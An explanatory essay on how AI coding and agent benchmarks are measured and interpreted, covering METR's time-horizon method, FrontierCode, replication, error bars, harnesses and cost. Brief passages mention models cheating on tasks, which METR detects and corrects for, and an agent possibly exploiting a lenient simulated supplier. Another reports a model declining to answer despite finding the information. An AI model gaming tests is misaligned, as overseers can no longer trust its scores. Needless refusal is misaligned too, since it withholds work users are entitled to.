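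Maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for how often they reject human work. Some of the rejected changes were only untidy, but others broke other parts of the program or did not fix the bug. GPT-5's code was noticeably lower in quality than the Claude models' code.

To check how often maintainers also reject human code, METR mixed in 47 human fixes that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore treated 68% as a perfect score, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would count as 50%. This adjustment reduced the average gap by which the models' acceptance rate fell below their benchmark score from 34.9 points to 24.2.

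With a sample of only 47, the true human rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%. Even at 54%, a gap of around 16 points would remain, so the reply explains only part of the difference.

Models also had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer normally reads the maintainer's comments and tries again. METR does not claim that the models couldn't write acceptable code, and it expects better instructions to fix many of the problems. Its results are a good reason not to read a 60% score as "resolves 60% of real bug reports", but they are weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which are much stronger than any in the study.

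FrontierCode judges code by the standards of open-source maintainers. The benchmark was developed by Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks for projects they look after, spending over 40 hours on each task. A maintainer lists the faults that would block a change, and any one of them reduces the score to zero. Other criteria, such as readability, earn partial credit. The agent must also write its own tests, which FrontierCode runs on the old code. They should fail there, because tests that pass have missed the fault in that code.

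One task is to add a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it to print every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines the old way. Users would see the same text either way. But if a programmer later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to send warnings to a file, only the first line of this warning would reach the file. The maintainer counted this as a blocking fault.

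Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version in October, with larger tasks and stricter criteria.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |

The stricter version separates the models better. Opus 5.5 leads Argon by 19 points on it, compared with 7 on the old version. The scores understate how many changes a maintainer would accept, because a change with no blocking faults can still lose points for style.

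FrontierCode also depends on each maintainer's taste. METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the human repairs that their own projects had accepted, so another maintainer might well have accepted the `LOG_WARNING()` change. Companies have their own conventions too, and models can't have learned those from public code. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tests agents on private code licensed from companies, on tasks such as correcting bills and calculating taxes. Claude Fable 5.1 came first in September with 38.8%. But Real-SWE has only ten tasks, so one task can move a model's score by as much as ten points.

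## Long tasks measured by human working time

Every coding benchmark has its own scale, so 64% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 45% on FrontierCode 2.0 don't combine into a measure of how much models have improved. METR, which ran the study of maintainers, measures tasks by how long they take a person, a unit that most people already understand.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page that METR updates as it tests new models, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in expert working time, that the model should complete with a given probability, usually 50%. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours.

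### Human time, running time and steps

A time horizon measures task difficulty, so it doesn't show how long an agent can run. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a whole program in one go and have less to look up. METR doesn't report running times, because they vary greatly with the harness and the company that hosts the model.

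Human working time also differs from the number of steps an agent takes. In OSWorld 2.0, for example, a faster computer would shorten the agent's time on an office job, and a tool that combines several actions would reduce its steps, but neither would change how long the job takes a person.

Developers often describe long tasks by how long the model ran. OpenAI's agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours, and Anthropic's searched DNA databases for 21 hours. Those results may be impressive, but the hours are not time horizons, which are based on how long a task takes a person. Suppose a programmer needs two hours to write a small accounting tool, and one model writes it in 20 minutes while another takes six hours. It is a two-hour task for both models, but the slower model's developer could truthfully announce that it had worked for six hours without help. A long run also doesn't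 show that an agent accomplished anything, since an agent caught in a loop could work for days and produce nothing.

A report of one long run also leaves out the runs that failed. "Worked for many hours" would be evidence of ability only if the developer also reported how long people need for the same job and how often the model completes it.

A model can fail at some tasks that are as long as its time horizon. GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running GPT-5 again only helps on the tasks with mixed results.

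A model's time horizon also depends on the subject of the tasks. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. A model that can handle programming tasks that take a person a day might therefore struggle with tasks in another field that take a person a few minutes.

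Finally, a long task has to be one connected piece of work. METR would count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since 1,000 people could each solve one. A typical long task is like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs.

### How METR calculates a horizon

METR first times skilled professionals doing the tasks, and pays them to work as quickly as possible. They have about five years' relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives a very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. Where METR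 has no successful attempt, a researcher estimates the time, sometimes with an expert's advice.

Next, METR chooses a harness for the model and adjusts it on a small separate set of tasks. The model then attempts every task in the main set, usually six to eight times, and each attempt either passes or fails. Software and human reviewers look for attempts in which the model cheated, and METR corrects the scores for those attempts. The whole process takes at least a week or two.

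METR now has a human time and a success rate for every task, and it fits a curve to them. In a detailed analysis of its method from March 2026, METR gives the formula for the curve, which can be written as:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *p* is the probability that the model succeeds, and *t* is the time the task takes a person. Fitting finds the values of *h* and *β* that best match the model's results. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *β* controls how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic curve has an S shape when task length is plotted on a logarithmic axis, where going from one hour to two is as big a step as going from ten to twenty.

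Some tasks are near copies of others, so METR reduces the weight of each task in a large family. Sixteen similar tasks together count as much as four unrelated ones.

Solving the equation for *t* gives the horizon at any probability *p*:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

A model with *h* = 12 hours and *β* = 0.6 has an 80% horizon of about 1.2 hours. For an 80% chance of success, 1/0.8 − 1 is 0.25. Raising 0.25 to the power 1/0.6, or about 1.67, gives roughly 0.099, and multiplying that by 12 hours gives the horizon. The same curve gives these chances of success for tasks of other lengths.

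| Time the task takes a person | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 1 hour | 82% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 33% |

These values are close to METR's corrected results for Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. A headline about a twelve-hour model would mislead an employer who needs the work to be right four times out of five, because the model is that reliable only on tasks that take people up to about an hour.

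At 99%, the formula gives a horizon of about 20 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend.

The method works only if longer tasks are harder for the model. With *β* at 0.6, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.5. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields. It left a benchmark out of the main analysis if, for most models, doubling the length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28, because human time then predicts too little about success. Horizons in the remaining fields also grew exponentially, but from different levels.

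### The results from 2025 to 2026

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* introduced the time horizon in March 2025. The best model then, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of just under an hour, compared with about two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019. Over those six years, the frontier horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. METR found that steady doubling fitted the data much better than a straight line or a curve that speeds up towards a vertical limit.

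In January 2026 METR expanded its test from 170 tasks to 228, according to *Time Horizon 1.1*. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because a description was confusing or a task was easy to cheat on. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest.

The new tasks changed the recent trend more than the long-run one.

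| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two long-run figures agree partly because METR had not retested the oldest models and used the same estimates for them in both. The recent trend became steeper because estimates for older models fell while those for newer ones rose. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The models had not changed, and METR found that its new testing software explained little of the difference. METR thinks the added tasks are probably of a slightly different kind from the old ones.

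Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR calculates such intervals by repeatedly drawing a random selection of its task families, tasks and attempts and refitting the curve each time. The interval is wide because Opus 4.6 could do most of the tasks, so the fit depended on a few long ones, many with estimated human times. No task in the set was longer than 30 hours, so the top of the interval is more than twice the length of any task the model had attempted.

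Cotra, who works at METR, forecast in mid-January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By early March she considered that forecast much too low, although she did not take the 12-hour figure literally.

METR first estimated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 14.5 hours, then found an error in its fitting procedure and corrected it on 3 March. The procedure penalized steep curves too heavily, which made every curve slightly too flat. Most of the tasks are much shorter than a strong model's horizon, so the data mainly determine the short-task end of its curve. If the curve is too flat, it falls to 50% at too long a task length, which overstates the horizon. The correction reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier models.

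In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a more powerful Anthropic model, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. It also warned on the page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks, so METR could say that the model was better than its predecessors but not by how much.

The same problem arose a month later with Claude Mythos 5. Before the model's release, METR (2026) tried to find an upper limit to its abilities by running it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, but could not find one. METR judged the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance, and a small amount of further evidence from Anthropic supported this view. That judgement is weak evidence that the trend was continuing, because a model well above the trend might also have exceeded what the 38 tasks could measure.

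METR published a new version of the chart on 20 November 2026, with tasks that take people far longer than those in the original set. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and add that progress is becoming harder to measure. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

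At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year. A rough check supports the figure. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon rose from 12 hours in February to 40 in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. That is a doubling about every four months. The two horizons come from different sets of tasks, so the agreement may be partly luck. Still, week-long tasks came earlier than in Lee's April projection, which assumed a doubling every six or seven months and put them in 2027.

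METR's original chart showed a doubling every seven months, not every four months as some press accounts of the update say. Four months is close to the doubling time METR calculated in January 2026 for the period since 2023.

A 50% horizon of a working week means the model is expected to complete about half of tasks that long. If its success rate falls with task length about as steeply as it did for Opus 4.6, its 80% horizon would be around four hours.

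### Tasks that need judgment

METR's standard tasks have clear instructions and results that a computer can check. Developers can train models most effectively on such work, because reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, needs a reliable way to recognise success. That is easy for code and mathematics but hard for a decision such as which research project to start. A time horizon measured on automatically checked tasks may therefore rise faster than a model's ability at other work.

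The November update includes tasks that depend on judgment and matter for AI research. In one, the model designs a new test of AI systems, and METR's researchers score the design. In another, the model scores philosophical arguments, a task on which models did worse than people.

Press accounts of the test designs differ from METR's own rating. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, says that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful. Faisal's article says no model "cleared the bar". METR's label for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 on this task is "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models from a year earlier.

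METR's label is the best guide because its researchers read the designs. By that label, models have gone from clearly inadequate to barely adequate in a year. The claim that no design was useful could still be true, since METR's staff might not use a barely adequate design. But the label contradicts the claim that no model met the standard, unless "borderline" counts as falling short.

These results cannot yet support a trend line because they rest on the opinions of a small group of researchers, and the step from "clearly below" to "borderline above" is not a numerical change that can be extrapolated. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work.

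METR had seen a similar weakness in Claude Mythos 5 in June. The model solved some software tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve, but it occasionally misread subtle instructions. On an open-ended research task, it judged poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered most. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

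### A few tasks can move the result

Critics have questioned nearly every step of METR's method, and some of the most useful criticism comes from METR itself.

*How to game the METR plot* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours, yet its estimated 50% horizon was only 59 minutes. The estimate was this low because the model failed every task in the two-to-four-hour range, which pulled the whole curve down. That range had only six samples, most of them cybersecurity contests in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. A developer could have lengthened its model's horizon considerably just by training it for those contests.

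METR agrees that the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty, and says that its confidence intervals already account for this uncertainty. The intervals often range from half the estimate to double it. Time Horizon 1.1 narrowed them. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

Adding more tasks did not remove the problem. METR recalculated each model's horizon without the tasks it has published, which are about 15% of the total. Most 50% horizons changed by no more than about 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of that drop came from removing four research-engineering tasks. Opus 4.6 passed 86% to 100% of its attempts at each, while Opus 4.5 had passed no more than half of its attempts at any of them.

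METR does not think Opus 4.6 succeeded because it had seen the solutions. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks, simple checks by METR found no sign of memorisation, and the model is also strong at similar tasks elsewhere. Even so, a handful of tasks accounted for most of a difference of nearly five hours.

### The shape of the curve

METR's choice of a logistic curve also affects the result. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* points out that there is no strong theoretical reason for success to follow this curve. When METR tried a range of other methods on Opus 4.6, the longest 50% horizon was about one and a half times the shortest, and the longest 80% horizon was about twice the shortest.

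Better results on short tasks can lower a model's estimated 50% horizon. In one experiment, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A logistic curve normally predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so when a model occasionally fails one, the fitted curve has to be flatter, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, which shortened the 50% horizon but lengthened the 80% horizon to over two hours.

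METR defends the logistic curve on the grounds that it predicts well. It removed one family of tasks at a time, fitted the curve to the rest, and checked the predictions for the removed family. The standard curve did about as well as most of the alternatives. The best predictions came from a version that gives every model the same slope. Under that version, the horizon of Opus 4.6 is only a little over eight hours, which is well inside the published interval but a third less than the headline figure.

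In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) questions whether a tenfold increase in human time always means the same increase in difficulty. He analysed 228 tasks and 26 models using a more flexible curve, and his estimates predicted results better than the standard ones. He found that difficulty for the models barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks but rises steadily outside that range. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

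The best models' time horizons passed through the easy range between 2023 and early 2025, rising from about four minutes for GPT-4 to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some of the fast growth in those years may therefore reflect the tasks more than the models. But the best models' horizons have been well above 30 minutes since then, so the easy range cannot explain why they have kept doubling every few months.

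### How long the work takes people

Human times are much less exact than they look on the chart. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. If METR records a task as taking 16 hours, the true length could easily be six hours.

Such errors make the strongest models' horizons too long, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are more likely to be ones that METR overestimated, just as the highest score in an exam often includes some luck. METR's rough correction would shorten the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, though METR warns that the true reduction could be anything from zero to 60%.

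Another bias works in the opposite direction, because METR averages only the successful human attempts. If four people try a task and only the two most skilled finish, their average time understates how long a typical person would take. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

More reassuringly, ErnestScribbler found that every variation in the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%. One type of systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short, but an error that doubles every model's horizon leaves the doubling time unchanged. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single horizon, at least as far as human timing is concerned. However, METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, which could have affected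 the trend, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

The people METR timed were also new to the work. A programmer who has maintained a billing system for five years might fix a fault in 20 minutes, while a newcomer would spend most of an afternoon finding the right file. METR acknowledges that its times are probably longer than professionals would take to do equivalent work in their own jobs. It recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new employee or a freelance contractor two hours. On that reading, a model with an eight-hour horizon can do work that would take an experienced employee less than a day.

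Leaving out the time people need to learn the code would create a different problem. In March 2025, METR compared its results with those from another set of coding tasks, whose time estimates excluded this learning time. The exclusion had a large effect on the estimates for short tasks, where learning the code can take longer than making the change. Both methods are valid, but the time horizons they produce are not comparable.

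### Clear instructions and messy work

METR's tasks are also unusually tidy, which keeps the test fair to both people and agents, but most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. In its original study, METR found that agents did worse on the messier tasks. In later work, their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons measured on real work inside OpenAI and Google are many times shorter than METR's trend suggests.

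In reply, METR largely agrees about the limits. It says an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs, because the tasks are tidy, cover few fields and assume little background knowledge. This is a good answer to the charge that the method is unsound, but it doesn't help readers who see only the chart. To them, "a week of human work" sounds like a week of their own work, but it means that a model has about an even chance of completing a well-specified technical job that would take a capable newcomer a week.

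### Running a simulated business

Some tests measure sustained work without timing people. In Vending-Bench, which Andon Labs introduced in 2025, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for months of simulated time. It must order stock from suppliers, set prices and pay a daily fee. The score depends on what the business is worth at the end.

None of these decisions is difficult, so the test mainly measures whether an agent can stay organized over a very long run. In the original study, even the best models had runs that went badly wrong. Some agents forgot orders or misread delivery dates, then started doing irrelevant things and rarely recovered. A set of separate tasks could miss this weakness because the agent starts fresh on each one.

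A simulation also has no fixed maximum score, so it stays useful for longer than a test with a pass mark. But its results are harder to interpret. Early profits pay for more stock, so a little luck at the start can lead to a large difference in final profits, and testers need many runs to separate skill from luck. An agent might also make money by exploiting a simulated supplier that accepts terms no real supplier would.

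## Whether a result survives a second run

Luck affects ordinary benchmarks as well as simulated businesses, because a model that answers a question correctly today may get it wrong tomorrow. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes Humanity's First Exam, a new Google DeepMind test that measures how often models get easy questions right every time. Even the best model, which is not one of Google's, scores 92.4%. A published score therefore comes from one experiment, and another run may give a different number.

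### Three grades of replication

An outsider can try to replicate a result in three ways, and a failure means something different in each case.

| What the outsider runs | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|
| The same test with the same settings | The first figure was wrong, lucky or badly described, or the model has changed since |
| The same test with another harness | The score belongs to the model and harness together, not to the model alone |
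| New tasks of the same kind | The gain was specific to the old tasks, perhaps because the model had met them in training |

A gain that reappears on new tasks is the most convincing, because neither memorised answers nor a quirk of the old tasks can explain it. A gain that disappears is harder to interpret, because new tasks are never exactly like the old ones. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index, with 60% of it using private questions or unpublished answers. Pearl (2026), in *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated*, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fell from fourth place to ninth.

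The model may have fallen because Moonshot had prepared it for the old public questions. The physicist Stephen Hsu offered another explanation, that Chinese companies have not made mathematics and science a priority. The new index also contains a different mix of tests, so we can't tell from the fall alone which explanation is right.

### Is a two-point gain real?

In the invented announcement at the start, the new model repairs 410 of 500 programs (82%) and the old one repairs 400 (80%). The standard error is how much a score would typically vary if testers drew a new set of similar tasks and ran the model again. For a score *p* on *n* pass-or-fail tasks, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which gives about 1.8 percentage points for the old model and 1.7 for the new one.

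If the two runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(1.8² + 1.7²), or about 2.5 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the true change could plausibly be anything from a loss of three points to a gain of seven.

But both models attempted the same 500 tasks, so the runs were not independent. If the set contains many easy tasks, both scores go up and the difference barely changes. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore recommends a paired comparison, task by task. Suppose the results were as follows.

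| | Old model solved it | Old model failed |
|---|---|---|
| New model solved it | 395 | 15 |
| New model failed | 5 | 85 |

Each task scores +1 if only the new model solved it, −1 if only the old one did, and 0 otherwise. The average score is 0.02, which is the two-point gain. The models differed on a share of 0.04 of the 500 tasks, so the standard error is √((0.04 − 0.02²)/500), or about 0.9 points. The interval now runs from 0.3 to 3.7 points. The new model is probably better at tasks like these, though perhaps only slightly.

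The paired comparison is the right one here, but it needs the result for every task. If the new model had solved 50 tasks that the old one missed and lost 40, the two percentages would not change, but the standard error would be 1.9 points and the gain could easily be luck. Readers with only the percentages can't tell these cases apart and have to use the wider margin of 2.5 points.

Both calculations also assume that the tasks are unrelated. The 2,500 questions in MGSM, a mathematics test, are 250 problems translated into ten languages. A model that fails a problem in French will probably fail it in German too, so the test provides much less evidence than 2,500 separate problems would. When Miller treated each group of related questions as a unit, the standard error on MGSM rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, it tripled from 0.44 to 1.34.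 Epoch AI notes that the tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 software projects, so an ordinary error margin is probably too narrow there as well.

### What Miller recommends

Miller asks testers to publish the standard error and the number of questions beside every score, to group related questions, and to compare models in pairs. Miller also recommends asking each question several times and averaging the results, which reduces the variation in the model's answers but not the variation from the choice of questions. In an example where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions, asking twice cuts the variance of the score by a third, asking four times cuts it by half, and no number of repeats cuts it by more than two thirds.

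Miller advises against lowering a model's temperature (the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words) to make its answers steadier, because this changes the behaviour under test and can increase the overall error.

The last recommendation is to work out in advance whether a test is large enough. Miller suggests at least 1,000 questions to detect a true difference of three points about 80% of the time. Miller's example gives 969, but an arithmetic error makes one variance 1/9 instead of 1/12, and the correct answer is about 730. Both numbers assume that the model's answers don't vary between attempts. If they vary as much as in the example about repeats, and the model gets one attempt at each question, the test needs about 3,600 questions. Most tests of agents are far smaller. For example, Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks and GDPx has 206.

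Published margins of error are often too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40% to 60% too small. If the 0.9 points above were too small by that much, the real figure would be between 1.5 and 2.2 points, and the two-point gain would no longer be convincing.

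### The same agent, several times

An average score doesn't show whether an agent that has solved a task would solve it again. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* covers 15 agents that researchers ran repeatedly on a customer-service test and on GAIA, a set of questions that need web research. For each task, the researchers calculate a consistency score, (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds nine times out of ten scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0.

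Consistency is useful only alongside accuracy, since an agent can be consistently wrong. The least accurate agent, which gets 16.7% of its answers right, has a consistency of 0.80. The Princeton team also measures other kinds of reliability, such as whether rewording an instruction changes the result. They find that accuracy has risen steadily over two years, while overall reliability has improved only a little.

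The team's first consistency formula wrongly gave a zero to every task on which an agent's results were mixed. Four outsiders independently spotted the mistake, which they could do because the team had published its method.

Repeated attempts can also make a score look much better. An agent with a 50% chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 94% chance of solving it at least once in four independent attempts. The 94% figure is meaningful when something, such as a proof checker, can identify the successful attempt. For a customer with no such check, the success rate on the first attempt is the more useful figure.

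### How settings change a score

Too little elicitation understates what a model can do, and elicitation aimed at one test can produce better results than users will get on their own work. The settings that matter most are the prompt, the tools, the harness and the computing budget.

The prompt matters least on simple question-and-answer tests. Epoch AI tried different prompt wordings and temperatures with OpenAI's gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question science test. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs with identical settings varied about as much.

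The wording of instructions can matter more for agents. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) examined a web-research test with instructions not to guess. They found that Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes declined to answer even when it had found the right information, which lowered its score.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) is a Princeton project that runs many models through the same testing software and records what each run costs. For the HAL paper, Kapoor and colleagues made 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, for about $40,000. They found that harnesses suit some models better than others. On Online Mind2Web, which tests agents on real websites, Claude models did better with the BrowserUse harness and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, so testing with only one of the two would have favoured one company's models.

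The way a tester connects to a model can also have a large effect on its score. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax found that scores on a customer-service test differed by 23 points between its own programming interface and the standard one. Some companies that host other developers' models cut answers short, and one ignored the setting for reasoning effort, so low, medium and high effort all gave the same score.

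More computing often raises a model's score. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, within the public leaderboard's spending limit. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, the model scored 87.5% with 172 times as much computing.

In HAL, more reasoning did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. That is close to what chance would produce if the extra reasoning had no effect. But "high" reasoning for the Claude models meant only 4,096 tokens, so the result is weak evidence about models that reason for much longer.

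### Three disagreements and an agreement

The largest disagreement over a harness concerns Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, where its score rose from 42% to 95%. HAL measured the 42% with its own harness, CORE-Agent. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic then got a much higher score with Claude Code, the company's coding tool. The HAL team spent three days checking this result, and its write-up, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, attributes 36 points of the increase to the new harness and 17 to correcting the grading by hand.

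The harness changed which model scored higher. With CORE-Agent, Opus 4.5 scored 42% and its predecessor, Opus 4.1, scored 51%. With Claude Code, Opus 4.5 scored 78% and Opus 4.1 scored 42%. The HAL team isn't sure why. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. If the first explanation is right, people who use Opus 4.5 with other software may see much less improvement.

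A similar dispute arose over ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games with unstated rules. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score puzzled OpenAI, because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game.

MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) traces the cause to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and eventually its record of older moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, which condenses a long history to fit in the context window. The score rose to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

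ARC Prize used a minimal harness to treat every model alike and prevent developers from building software around the puzzles. François Chollet, who created the test, accepted OpenAI's settings because they were not made for ARC-AGI-3 and any customer can use them. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports his condition that testers clearly state the settings and the cost. It is sensible to allow settings that any customer can use and exclude software that would be useless outside the test.

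By September, ARC Prize was publishing results for both the standard harness and one that preserves the model's reasoning. With the reasoning-preserving harness, ARC Prize matched OpenAI's 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, at a cost of $19,000. With the standard harness, the model scored 62.7%, at a cost of $26,000.

The third disagreement came from how the computers running the tests enforced memory limits. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. Anthropic's system stopped any task that exceeded its memory allowance, even for a moment, while the leaderboard's system was more lenient. Anthropic then ran the same Claude model under six memory settings, and it scored six points higher with no limit than with the strictest limit.

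Raising the memory allowance to about three times the recommended amount mostly prevented crashes and had no clear effect on the score. Beyond that, agents began to solve tasks with memory-intensive methods, such as installing large software packages. The test therefore favours economical programming when the limit is strict and good use of available resources when it is loose. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads below three points unless the testers have documented and matched their set-ups.

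On GPQA Diamond, outside runs agreed with the developers' scores. For Epoch AI's comparison, it chose one model from each of eight companies.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Epoch AI's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 2.0 |
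| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | 2.7 |

No score differs from Epoch AI's by more than one standard error. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used one from another tester that the company had endorsed. Six of the seven scores that developers published are higher than Epoch AI's, by an average of about 1.4 points. This could be due to chance or slightly better elicitation. Epoch AI's error margins also allow for chance in which questions are on the test, but both sides used the same questions, so a paired comparison would have been better at detecting a small exaggeration in the developers' scores.

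Some differences in method hardly change a model's score. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because they don't run reliably on its computers. Leaving them out would change GPT-5 mini's score on the test's own leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%.

### What a score costs

An agent can often raise its score by spending more, so a score is hard to interpret without its cost. Princeton University's *CORE-Bench Hard* lists both for 49 agents, and these seven show that the two can be only weakly related. The scores predate the corrections to the grading. The last column is the total cost divided by the number of tasks solved, out of 45.

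| Model | Harness | Score | Total cost | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | 77.8% | $87 | $2.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Code | 62.2% | $68 | $2.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | CORE-Agent | 51.1% | $412 | $17.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CORE-Agent | 42.2% | $169 | $8.89 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Code | 42.2% | $332 | $17.46 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | CORE-Agent | 20.0% | $13 | $1.39 |
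| GPT-OSS-120B | HAL Generalist | 8.9% | $2 | $0.51 |

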